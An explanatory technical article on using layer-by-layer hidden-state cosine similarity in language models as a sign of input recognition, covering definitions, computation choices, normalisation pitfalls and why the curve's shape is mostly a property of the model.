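# Layer-by-layer hidden-state similarity as a sign that a language model recognises an input

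## What the similarity signal is, and four things "recognise" can mean

A large language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every piece of the text. Layer-to-final similarity measures how closely each layer's vector resembles the final layer's. Plotting it across the layers gives a curve that shows how early the model's internal state comes to resemble its final state. Several research groups interpret this curve as a sign that the model recognises the input.

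Companies often keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot look up whether a model has already seen an exam question. The model's answers may not show this either, since a model can write fluently about a basketball player who does not exist. The similarity signal is appealing because anyone who can download the model can read its internal vectors, and comparing them takes little compute. It is harder to establish whether the similarity curve tracks recognition or only the length and genre of the text and the design of the model.

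### From tokens to hidden states

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper that presents a browser tool for looking inside models. The transformer then looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

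The layers come next. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers in its smallest version and 48 in its largest. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions. A multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network, then processes each position separately.

Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and point out that at any depth it is simply the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. The hidden state is the value of that total for one token position after a given layer. Write h(ℓ) for the hidden state after layer ℓ, u(ℓ) for the update that layer ℓ adds, and L for the number of layers. Then

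h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + u(ℓ)

and therefore

h(L) = h(ℓ) + u(ℓ+1) + … + u(L).

So the last hidden state contains every earlier one as a term in a sum, which gives some reason to expect it to resemble them. The sum does not guarantee a resemblance, because a later layer can cancel what an earlier layer added, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

The output layer turns the hidden state from the last layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step converts the scores into probabilities. The model makes such a prediction at every position of the input, not just at the end. To write a reply, the software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

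### The similarity profile

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1, although one is twice as long as the other. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96.

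Layer-to-final similarity applies this to two hidden states at the same token position, one from layer ℓ and one from the last layer:

S(ℓ) = h(ℓ) · h(L) / (‖h(ℓ)‖ ‖h(L)‖)

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*. The similarity profile is the list S(1), S(2), …, S(L) for one input. Its last entry is always 1 because S(L) is the final state's similarity to itself.

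A toy model with two-entry vectors shows how such a profile behaves. Let the embedding be (1, 0), and let each of three layers add (0, 1). The hidden states are then (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), and the profile is 0.89, 0.99, 1. The profile rises at each layer because repeated addition tends to produce a rising curve, even though every layer did the same thing and there was nothing for the model to recognise.

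The hypothesis is that a model's intermediate states approach the final state earlier, or more steadily, for an input it knows than for one it does not. Park (2025), in *Does This Look Familiar to You?*, calls the list of similarities an "awareness vector" and feeds it to a trained classifier, in a method called KAMIR.

Wei and colleagues studied when a model could stop computing before its last layer. In almost all their models, the hidden-state curve varied little from input to input, and they concluded that its shape is largely a property of the model. If so, recognition could only show up as small departures from the curve that inputs share.

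The final state is also an odd reference point, because it serves next-token prediction, which is not the same as representing the input most fully. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of several models on a large set of tasks that use a text's vector as a summary of its meaning. It reports that some intermediate layer, often near the middle, beat the last one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. A middle state may therefore represent the input well even if it differs greatly from the final one.

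Cosine similarity also ignores length. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) scored answers by how far hidden states moved across layers and over time. Replacing distance with cosine similarity made the scores much worse on reasoning models from the Qwen3 family, but on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, the cosine versions could match or beat the original. The result does not carry over directly, because these scores measure movement between states rather than similarity to the last one, but it shows that direction can miss information that length holds.

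### The logit lens

The idea of reading a middle layer as a draft of the last one comes from the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model's output layer gives each token a score, called a logit, and normally receives only the final hidden state. The logit lens applies the output layer to an intermediate state instead, which gives the next-token prediction the model would make if it stopped there. This is possible because hidden states have the same number of entries at every depth, and the result often makes sense because each layer adds to the previous hidden state rather than replacing it.

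In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. In a workshop they ran for philosophy students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of pairs (man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress) that ended with "pilot" and a blank. Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

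These draft predictions tend to improve with depth. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes the sequence of predictions as a trajectory that usually converges smoothly on the final output. Early convergence means that a prediction or a similarity profile comes close to its final value well before the last layer.

The intermediate predictions need careful interpretation, though. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, but a version with a learned translation step for each layer did. The earlier layers held the information in a form that the output layer could not decode. Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

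Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the logit lens to several model families and saw very little progress towards the final prediction in the first half of the network. They propose that early layers join tokens into words and names, the next layers build up features of the context, and only the second half uses these to predict the next token. If so, a model could identify a famous name long before its draft prediction resembled the final one, and the drafts might not show when that happened.

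The similarity profile leaves the output layer out and compares the vectors themselves. It therefore gives one number per layer, with no word attached.

### Four meanings of "recognise"

The sentence "LeBron James bought a second-hand tuba in Ghent on Thursday" is almost certainly new, so no model has memorised it. But the name LeBron James will have appeared many times in any large model's training data. Whether the model recognises the sentence therefore depends on which of four meanings of "recognise" is intended.

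"Recognise" can mean that the input is about things the model probably met in training, whether or not it saw that exact text. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested this with basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They found directions in the hidden states of Google's Gemma 2 models that responded to one group and hardly at all to the other. One responds to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", another to the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The separation was best in the middle layers, which fits the stages that Lad and colleagues propose. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every question about the entities in the test.

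Park instead separates familiar from unfamiliar texts by date. Familiar texts concern well-known people, companies and events from before the model's release, and unfamiliar ones concern later events, films and scientific papers. This is easier to apply at scale but less exact because, as Park acknowledges, a text about a new event can contain many old names.

Memorised text is a much narrower category, covering only text that the model can reproduce word for word because it was in the training data. It is difficult to show that training is the reason. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had the model OLMo 2 32B complete the last ten tokens of Wikipedia passages. It reproduced the endings of passages outside its training data about 24% as often as the endings of passages inside it. It could reproduce the unseen endings because the prose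 was predictable, so they insist on comparing any suspected case with similar text that the model cannot have seen. Failure to reproduce a passage is also weak evidence that the passage was not in the training data, since a model does not memorise everything it trains on.

Models can also learn facts from a document without memorising its wording. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) trained models on documents about invented events to tell the two apart, and notes that this happens very often. The distinction complicates tests of contamination, where benchmark questions have probably leaked into the training data. *LogitTrace* (2025), for instance, sorts contaminated items from clean ones by how the model's draft predictions change across layers. Such a detector has to respond to exposure to the question itself, not merely to an easy or well-known topic.

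A third target is membership of a reference distribution. An out-of-distribution input differs in kind from some stated set of examples, so whether an input qualifies depends on the set. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) summarises a chosen collection of examples at each layer and measures how far a new input lies from it. *DICE* (2024) uses GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, as its reference. The harder competition problems in another benchmark, MATH, therefore count as out of distribution, even though a model may have trained on them. The tuba sentence is out of distribution relative to GSM8K but might pass as typical in a collection of sentences about athletes.

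Researchers sometimes want to use all of the pretraining data as the reference. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) explains that this rarely works because the training corpora are so large that nobody can say precisely what they leave out. To get round this, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained from scratch on simple, machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, then adds such errors to the test inputs. This gives "new to the model" a clear meaning, which it seldom has for a commercial chatbot.

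The last target is confidence in an answer, measured by a score that is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence even when it has the correct fact. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, picked trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then put the same questions in a slightly different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some answers were now wrong, and in the main experiments between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers still scored above the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) accordingly treats knowledge and certainty as two separate axes.

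The four are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Famous subjects appear often in training data, models memorise famous texts because they are copied so many times, and questions about famous things are easier to answer. A score that responds to one target will therefore often appear to work for the others until someone tests it on cases like the tuba sentence. Terminology can add to the confusion. *DICE* uses the term "in-distribution contamination", which combines resemblance to a benchmark with exposure to it.

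### Counting pairs with AUROC

Studies of all four targets commonly report their results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

Suppose a score gives three familiar texts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and gives two unfamiliar texts 0.6 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a familiar text with an unfamiliar one. The familiar text scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank unfamiliar texts above familiar ones. Reversing the sign of the score fixes this, but the researcher has to choose the direction using other data, or the detector is being fitted to the test.

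AUROC needs no cut-off between "familiar" and "unfamiliar", so it is useful for comparing detectors but doesn't show how many false alarms a user would get at any particular cut-off. It also doesn't show why a detector ranked the texts as it did. If the three familiar texts above were each 300 tokens long and the two unfamiliar ones 120, ranking them by length would get all six pairs right, for a perfect AUROC of 1, without running a language model.

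## Computing a similarity profile for one input

Computing a similarity profile takes one run of the model and a few lines of code. The definition leaves some choices open, including which token to use and which version of the last hidden state to compare the others with. These choices can change the shape of the profile for the same text, so profiles from two studies are comparable only if the researchers made the same choices.

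### The procedure

The simplest version uses the last token of the input, with no averaging:

```
tokens = tokenise(text)
states = run_model(tokens, keep_hidden_states = yes)
         # states[0] is the embedding, states[1] to states[L] are the layers
t      = position of the last token
final  = states[L] at position t

for layer = 1 to L - 1:
    h = states[layer] at position t
    S[layer] = dot(h, final) / (length(h) * length(final))

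return S
```

Suppose a four-layer model has hidden states with three entries each, and for some text these states are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 2). The last state has length 3. Its dot product with the first state is 1, and the first state has length 1, so the first similarity is 1/3, or 0.33. The second is 3/(3√2), or 0.71, and the third is 5/(3√5), or 0.75.

The loop stops one layer early because the last entry is always 1. Park's formula for KAMIR includes that entry, but a constant cannot help a classifier tell two inputs apart. Including it also inflates any average across layers, and in the example it raises the mean from 0.60 to 0.70. The entry is still a useful check on the code, because any value other than 1 means the program has compared two different positions or two versions of the last state.

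Many researchers run models with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which returns the hidden states as a list. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the list holds the embedding output plus one entry for each layer. The 12-layer version of GPT-2 therefore gives 13 entries, and code written for 12 can easily mislabel every layer by one place. Each token's embedding contains no information about the rest of the text, so the loop begins at layer 1.

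Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 entries in each hidden state, so a 300-token text produces about 39 million numbers. A profile at a single position needs only 131,072 of them, and the program can discard the rest.

### Choosing the token position

In these models, attention brings in information only from earlier positions, so only the last position's state can reflect the whole text. For this reason, Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use that state to represent each prompt.

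The hidden state at the last token also has to predict what comes next, so it depends on which token is last. After a question mark the model has to begin an answer, while after "the" it probably has to produce a noun. If the familiar texts in an experiment all end in a full stop and a length limit has cut the unfamiliar ones off mid-sentence, their profiles could differ for that reason alone.

Chat models normally receive the user's text inside a template that ends with the same marker tokens each time. With the template, every input has the same last token, but the hidden state there belongs to the marker and is used to predict the start of the reply. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), a study of classifiers that detect harmful requests, left out the template and the start token so that each base model and the models derived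 from it received identical tokens. It averaged the hidden states over the last eight positions.

KAMIR uses a later position. Park gives the model the raw text, without a task description or answer options, lets it write up to 100 tokens, and collects the hidden states when it generates the last one. Park chose this position because the state there contains information from the input and from everything the model has written. Including the model's own answer is a drawback when testing whether the model recognises the input. Two equally familiar passages can produce different profiles because one reply is a short sentence and the other reaches the 100-token limit. If the software samples tokens from the model's probabilities, even the same passage can give a different profile on each run.

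Using the last token of the prompt avoids this problem, since nothing the model writes later can affect its hidden states. Generated tokens make more sense for assessing the answer. *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (Bu, Zou and colleagues) computes a profile for every generated token to estimate whether the answer is correct.

"The state at the final generated token" can also mean either the state used to generate that token or the state at the token's own position. If a model replies "Paris.", the state used to generate the full stop is at the position of "Paris". The full stop gets its own state only if the software runs the model once more over the completed text. In an informal check posted in reply to the Hugging Face forum thread *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, one user compared the two kinds of state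 in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B and found only moderate cosine similarity between them. The ambiguity affects published methods too. Park describes collecting states while the model generates the final token, which suggests the first meaning, but the stated reason is that the state includes information from the final token itself, which suggests the second.

The software's default settings may determine which tokens' hidden states are saved without the researcher noticing. vLLM, a program for running models efficiently, saves only the states of prompt tokens unless the user also asks for those of output tokens, according to its *Hidden State Extraction*.

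### Averaging over tokens

A profile at one position can depend heavily on one token, so some researchers average over several. They can average the hidden states at each layer and then compute the similarities, or compute the similarities at each position and then average those. The two methods can give very different results. For example, a text might have two tokens whose states are (1, 0) and (0, 1) at a middle layer, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) at the last layer. Each token's middle state is at right angles to its final state, so the average similarity is 0. But the average state is (0.5, 0.5) at both layers, so the similarity between the averages is 1.

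Averaging the states also gives more weight to tokens with long vectors, and some are very long. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) measured vector lengths in T5, an older Google model. At layer 5 the median was about 66 and the 99th percentile was about 1,686, roughly 25 times the median. The first token in GPT-2 is an extreme case. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that its vector length grows explosively at layer 2 of the smallest model and between layers 7 and 13 of the largest, then shrinks back towards its original value in the final layers.

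If the first token's hidden state is much larger than the others, the average state can depend on the length of the text. For example, a first state with 25 times the norm of each other state accounts for 74% of the summed norms in a 10-token text but only 20% in a 100-token text. A profile built from averaged states could then differ between short and long texts even if familiarity had no effect on it. No text precedes the first token, so leaving its state out of the average loses little information.

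Averaging the similarities gives each position equal weight, so long vectors don't count for more than short ones. But it can dilute a signal that is present at only a few positions. In the sentence about LeBron James and the tuba, the famous name takes up a small share of the tokens, so the average would mostly reflect the words about buying a tuba in Ghent.

KAMIR splits a document into passages of a fixed number of tokens, computes a similarity profile for each passage and averages the profiles. The fixed length makes the passages more comparable, but the cuts can fall in the middle of a sentence.

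### Before or after the final normalisation

Most language models normalise the hidden-state vector between the last layer and the output layer. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. It usually also adds a learned offset. RMSNorm, which the Llama and Qwen models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

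The division in the normalisation step doesn't affect cosine similarity because it changes only the vector's length. The gains do affect it because they stretch some entries more than others, which changes the vector's direction. In LayerNorm, subtracting the mean can also change the direction. Schulte and Rügamer found the effect so large that they left the last layer out of most of their plots.

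In the four-layer example, a final RMSNorm with gains of 3, 1 and 1 would change the direction of the last state from (1, 2, 2) to (3, 2, 2). This can distort its similarity to the earlier states. The researcher can compare all the states before normalisation, normalise all of them, or compare unnormalised earlier states with a normalised last state.

| States compared | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
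|---|---|---|---|
| All before normalisation | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| All after normalisation | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Earlier states before, last state after | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Both consistent versions rise at every layer. The mixed version dips at layer 3, and someone looking for signs of recognition might mistake the dip for a change in how the model interprets the text.

Some widely used software produces the mixed version by default. Hugging Face warns that some models normalise or otherwise process the last state before returning it. For Llama and Qwen2 models, for example, Transformers applies the final RMSNorm to the last state and returns all the others unnormalised. Running the procedure above on one of these models without correction would therefore give the third row of the table.

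The same problem produced misleading plots in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*. The plots showed dips at layer 10 of GPT-2 and layer 5 of T5, which suggested that simple methods could read less from those layers. An audit of the code showed that it compared earlier states with a last state that was already normalised, and that the T5 plot showed the same final output twice. Applying the final normalisation to T5's layer 5 raised the amount recovered from it by 21 percentage points.

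Two libraries can give different profiles for the same model and text. vLLM can save the last layer's output, but without the normalisation. TransformerLens, a library for studying the insides of models, also returns unnormalised states unless the user sets the `apply_ln` option (TransformerLens, *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*). It can also centre the weights that write to the residual stream (TransformerLens, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*). In a model with LayerNorm, this does not change the predictions, because LayerNorm subtracts the average anyway, but it can change the stored states and therefore the profile.

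There are two ways to make a profile consistent. One is to attach a hook, a small function that copies the last layer's output before the model normalises it, so that the profile compares the running totals in the residual stream. The other is to apply the final normalisation to every earlier state, so that the profile compares the vectors that the output layer would receive if the model stopped at each layer. Model families store the final normalisation under different names, so code that uses the second method on several models has to find it in each one. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) includes a helper function that looks for it in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and MPT models.

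When hidden states are averaged over tokens, the order of averaging and normalising also affects the result. Normalising first brings the tokens' vectors to similar lengths, which stops the long ones from dominating the average.

The formulas in Park and in Bu and colleagues refer only to the final layer's hidden state, which could mean either version, so reproducing their profiles requires the code or the exact library settings.

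### Cosine, distance or divergence

Cosine similarity is the usual measure, and the main alternative that works on the same vectors is Euclidean distance, the length of the difference between two states. In the four-layer example the distances to the last state are 2.83, 2.24 and 2.00. The two measures are related by

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 ‖a‖ ‖b‖ cos(a, b)

so distance combines the angle between two states with their lengths. If both vectors have length 1, the right-hand side becomes 2 − 2 cos(a, b), and distance contains nothing that cosine does not.

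Hidden states differ in length between layers. Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and found that the average length of the last token's state grew across the hidden layers in all three. An early state is therefore likely to be far from the final one partly because it is shorter. Distance preserves any information in this growth, but a distance profile will fall with depth for almost any input in which the growth occurs.

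A third option is to compare predictions. The logit lens turns each intermediate state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a divergence measures how far these probabilities are from the final ones. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(v) is the final probability of token v, and q(v) is its probability at an earlier layer, the divergence is

Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

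summed over the vocabulary. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same and has no upper limit.

This divergence is easier to interpret than an angle because it concerns what the model would write. Bu and colleagues first tried this measure and found that it generally fell with depth, but the curves for individual tokens were highly irregular. They attribute the noise to the logit lens's known difficulty decoding early states. A learned translation step for each layer would help but takes extra computation, so they switched to cosine similarity. Cosine similarity requires no decoding, but a layer that holds the right information in a different form will still have a low similarity to the last layer.

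The logit lens's predictions can change unevenly from layer to layer, as a small example in the TransformerLens documentation shows. A tiny model with eight layers reads "Why did the chicken cross the". The logit lens ranks "road" at 4,442 after the embedding, then at 382, 982, 1,160, 408, 145, 78, 387 and 6 after the eight layers. Ranks are counted from 0, so 6 means seventh place. The logit lens also takes more computation than cosine similarity. This model's hidden states have 64 entries and its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the logit lens computes 50,257 scores at each layer, whereas a cosine similarity needs only a few sums over 64 entries.

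*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* uses a variant that passes each intermediate state through the model's last layer before the normalisation and the output layer. The prediction then gets the same final processing as the real output, but it reflects the last layer's computation as well as the intermediate state.

### Very large coordinates

A cosine similarity adds up the products of matching entries, so a few very large entries can determine nearly all of it. Adding a fourth coordinate of 10 to each state in the four-layer example gives (1, 0, 0, 10), (1, 1, 0, 10), (1, 2, 0, 10) and (1, 2, 2, 10). This raises the first three similarities from 0.33, 0.71 and 0.75 to 0.96, 0.98 and 0.98.

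The original three coordinates still contribute 1, 3 and 5 to the dot products, but the new coordinate contributes 100 to each. The gap between the first and third similarities shrinks from 0.41 to 0.02, so a reader of the new curve might conclude that the model had reached its final state by the first layer. The distances stay at 2.83, 2.24 and 2.00 because subtracting one state from another cancels any coordinate that is the same in both.

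Large coordinates can also lower the curve. If the fourth coordinate is 0 at the first layer, 10 at the second and third, and 0 again at the last, the first three layers' similarities to the last are 0.33, 0.10 and 0.16. The second and third similarities are low even though the other three coordinates move towards their final values as before. Using distance instead does not fix this, because the fourth coordinate adds 100 to the squared distance at both middle layers. The first token in GPT-2, whose state grows suddenly and later shrinks, could produce such a curve.

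Researchers have several names for these effects. "Rogue dimensions" are coordinates large enough to dominate a similarity measure, and "massive activations" are individual entries far larger than the rest. "Anisotropy" is the broader tendency of hidden states from unrelated inputs to point in similar directions.

This tendency can vary widely between models. Schulte and Rügamer compared the last-token states of different prompts at the same layer and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in the Llama and Mistral models but about 0.8 in Pythia, with little change across the layers they plotted. So two unrelated Wikipedia passages in Pythia can have a similarity that would look like strong agreement in Llama. The averages aren't enough to tell whether Pythia's high similarity comes from a few coordinates or from a direction spread over many. The measurements also compare different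 prompts at one layer, whereas a profile compares one prompt at different layers. But if most of a state is common to all prompts, most of its similarity to the final state may be too, which leaves little room for differences due to recognition.

A simple test is to remove the coordinates with the largest average size and compute the profile again. If the curve changes sharply, those coordinates were producing much of its shape. The forum user who examined Qwen2.5-0.5B tried a similar removal with trained probes and found that most of the probes' results remained. But a probe learns its own weight for each coordinate, so it could have been relying on smaller coordinates.

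### Centring and standardising

The usual remedies use a collection of reference inputs. Centring subtracts the collection's average hidden state at each layer from the new input's state at that layer. If the reference states in the example average (0, 0, 0, 10) at every layer, centring removes the fourth coordinate's contribution and restores the similarities of 0.33, 0.71 and 0.75. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the collection, so that coordinates that vary widely no longer outweigh the others. Tsatsos standardises hidden states for this reason before training a classifier on them.

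Both remedies make the profile depend on the collection. *LLM Microscope* (2025) took its averages and variances from separate portions of its two question sets, TriviaQA and MMLU, so that the reference data would resemble the test data without overlapping it. With a less suitable collection, such as news articles for a test on medical questions, the centred profile would partly measure how far the input is from news. The method would then be closer to detecting out-of-distribution inputs than familiar ones.

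Centring can also magnify noise. When an input is very typical of the collection, subtracting the average leaves a short vector whose direction may be mostly noise, and cosine similarity ignores length. Standardising has a similar effect on single coordinates, because it scales up those that hardly vary to the same spread as the rest.

Standardising each layer by its own standard deviations also distorts comparisons between layers. It stretches the earlier state and the final state by different amounts, which changes the angle between them even if the original vectors were identical. Tsatsos met the same problem when comparing two models, and divided the states of both by the standard deviations of one. A researcher could likewise use the last layer's standard deviations for every layer, although these may suit the early layers badly.

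*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids an outside collection by standardising each coordinate across the tokens of a single response. This removes the effect of coordinates that stay large throughout the response, but it also removes anything else that stays constant, including any shift that familiarity might cause equally at every token. The method also needs a reasonably long response, because the average over a single token is that token's own state, and subtracting it leaves zero.

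*LLM Microscope* trained classifiers on hidden states with and without standardising them and found virtually identical performance. Those classifiers received the hidden states themselves, so they could learn to give a large coordinate a small weight. But KAMIR's classifier receives only the list of similarities, which the large coordinates have already influenced.

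## Reading the shape of the profile across depth

Similarity usually starts low, rises slowly through most of the layers, then climbs steeply near the end. The lengths and angles of the layers' updates can explain much of this shape.

### Why the curve rises without recognition

The last hidden state is the state at layer ℓ plus everything the later layers add. Call the sum of those later updates R. Suppose R is orthogonal to h(ℓ), meaning at right angles to it, and r times as long. R then contributes nothing to the dot product of h(ℓ) and h(L), which is just ‖h(ℓ)‖². By Pythagoras, the last state has length ‖h(ℓ)‖√(1 + r²). Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

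S(ℓ) = 1 / √(1 + r²)

If the remaining updates add up to three times the length of the current state, the similarity is 0.32. It is 0.71 if they are equally long and 0.89 if they are half as long. As fewer layers remain, the remaining updates tend to shrink relative to the current state, and the similarity rises. This happens whatever the text is about and whether or not the model has seen it before.

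If every update is orthogonal to everything before it, the formula can also be written as S(ℓ) = ‖h(ℓ)‖ / ‖h(L)‖, so the profile shows how the state's length grows. The table compares two imaginary 32-layer models. In one, the embedding and all the updates have the same length. In the other, the state grows 10% longer at each layer.

| Layer | Equal updates | 10% growth per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
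| 16 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 24 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 28 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 31 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The first column is roughly what an untrained model should produce. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that the attention and MLP blocks of a newly initialised transformer add updates of the same expected length, because each block receives normalised input. Random vectors with thousands of entries are also nearly orthogonal. So even an untrained model should have a rising profile.

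The second column looks much more like the curves of trained models. The growth in state length with depth that Schulte and Rügamer found could therefore explain a good part of the usual shape.

Real updates are not exactly orthogonal to the states they join. If c is the cosine between R and h(ℓ), the formula becomes

S(ℓ) = (1 + rc) / √(1 + 2rc + r²)

With r = 1, a c of −0.3 lowers the similarity from 0.71 to 0.59, and a c of 0.3 raises it to 0.81.

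Csordás and colleagues measured a related angle, between each layer's update and the state it was added to, in Llama and Qwen models, mostly on ten random problems from GSM8K. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was near zero at the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then mostly negative until around the middle, where it switched sharply to positive. They interpret a negative value as a layer erasing existing features and a positive value as strengthening them. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same sequence in models of different sizes, with the switch at a similar relative depth.

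This pattern could lower the early part of the profile, since a state that later layers partly erase will be less similar to the final one. But the c in the formula depends on all the later updates together, not on the cosine of a single update. A layer can also erase one feature and write a new one in the same step, and Csordás and colleagues note that the new feature would not show up in the cosine.

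They also measured the length of each update relative to the state. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio fell sharply around the middle layers and seemed to grow again in the last few. Large updates at the very end keep r high until late, which would help explain why the profile is steep at the end.

### How much of the shape belongs to the model

Wei and colleagues compared profiles from eight models in the Llama (2, 3 and 4), Qwen (2 and 3), GPT-OSS (OpenAI's open-weight models) and Mamba (1 and 2) families. The Mamba models are state space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention.

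Each model answered the same 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school arithmetic), HumanEval (programming) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). The prompts contained no worked examples. The researchers turned off random sampling and capped answers at 1,024 tokens.

They compared each layer with the last in three ways. The first was the cosine similarity of the hidden states, which is the profile as defined here. For the second, they compared the scores that the logit lens gives to all tokens. The third was the overlap between the ten highest-scoring tokens at each layer and at the last.

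Most models showed the usual slow rise. In Llama2-7B, from 2023, similarity rose earlier and more smoothly than in newer models such as Llama3-8B and the Qwen models, where it stayed below moderate levels for most of the depth and then climbed sharply. A late rise in a newer model is therefore not evidence that the input is unfamiliar.

The three measures sometimes gave different results. In GPT-OSS-20B, the similarity of the token scores to the final ones was high and stable from early on, while the top-ten overlap fluctuated. In Qwen2-7B, this similarity was low or negative for most of the network, although the top-ten overlap rose in later layers. A model can therefore show early convergence on one measure but not on another.

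The profile also changes during training, as Wei and colleagues found by running copies of Pythia-12B saved at intervals. It began as a nearly straight line and gradually bowed, until the final version had a long stretch of low similarity in its middle layers. The model presumably recognised far more text by the end of training, yet its middle layers were less similar to its last layer. Across versions of a model, higher similarity therefore does not mean more knowledge.

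The researchers give each model a single score between 0 and 1, which combines the share of layers the model could skip with how similar the result would then be. They conclude that newer generations score lower, but the trend is uneven. The score falls from 0.52 for Llama2-7B to 0.46 for Llama3-8B, but rises from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.51 for Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B has the highest score they list, 0.59. The score also depends on the similarity of token scores, so it describes the hidden-state profile only indirectly.

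The hidden-state curve's standard deviation was small in almost all the models, so Wei and colleagues regard the curve's shape as largely a property of the model. The derivation above suggests a possible explanation. If a model's layers add updates of about the same relative size and angle to every input, every input will have about the same curve.

### Measuring departures from the average profile

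If most of the curve is common to all inputs, the natural step is to subtract the common part. Wei and colleagues did not do this, because they were asking which models could stop early. It takes a reference set of texts and the model's profile for each one. Let m(ℓ) be the average similarity at layer ℓ across the set, and s(ℓ) the standard deviation. For a new input,

D(ℓ) = S(ℓ) − m(ℓ)

Z(ℓ) = D(ℓ) / s(ℓ)

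D is the deviation in units of cosine similarity, and Z expresses it in standard deviations. Here is an invented example with three layers:

| | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference average m | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation s | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| New input S | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Deviation D | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Standardised Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The new input's raw curve rises like any other, but the deviations show that its hidden state is unusually close to its final state at layer 10, somewhat closer than usual at layer 20 and ordinary by layer 30. An effect like the "early stabilisation" that some researchers describe on familiar mathematics problems would look something like this.

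Subtracting each layer's average makes the difference easier to see but doesn't add information. It shifts every input's score at a given layer by the same amount, so their ranking and the AUROC stay the same. A trained classifier such as KAMIR's can learn to allow for the average without being given it. Dividing by the standard deviation matters when averaging several layers into one score, because it stops the layers with the widest spread from dominating the result.

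Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so their similarity scores tend to deviate from the average together. Ten consecutive layers with scores two standard deviations above average are much weaker evidence than ten independent measurements that high would be.

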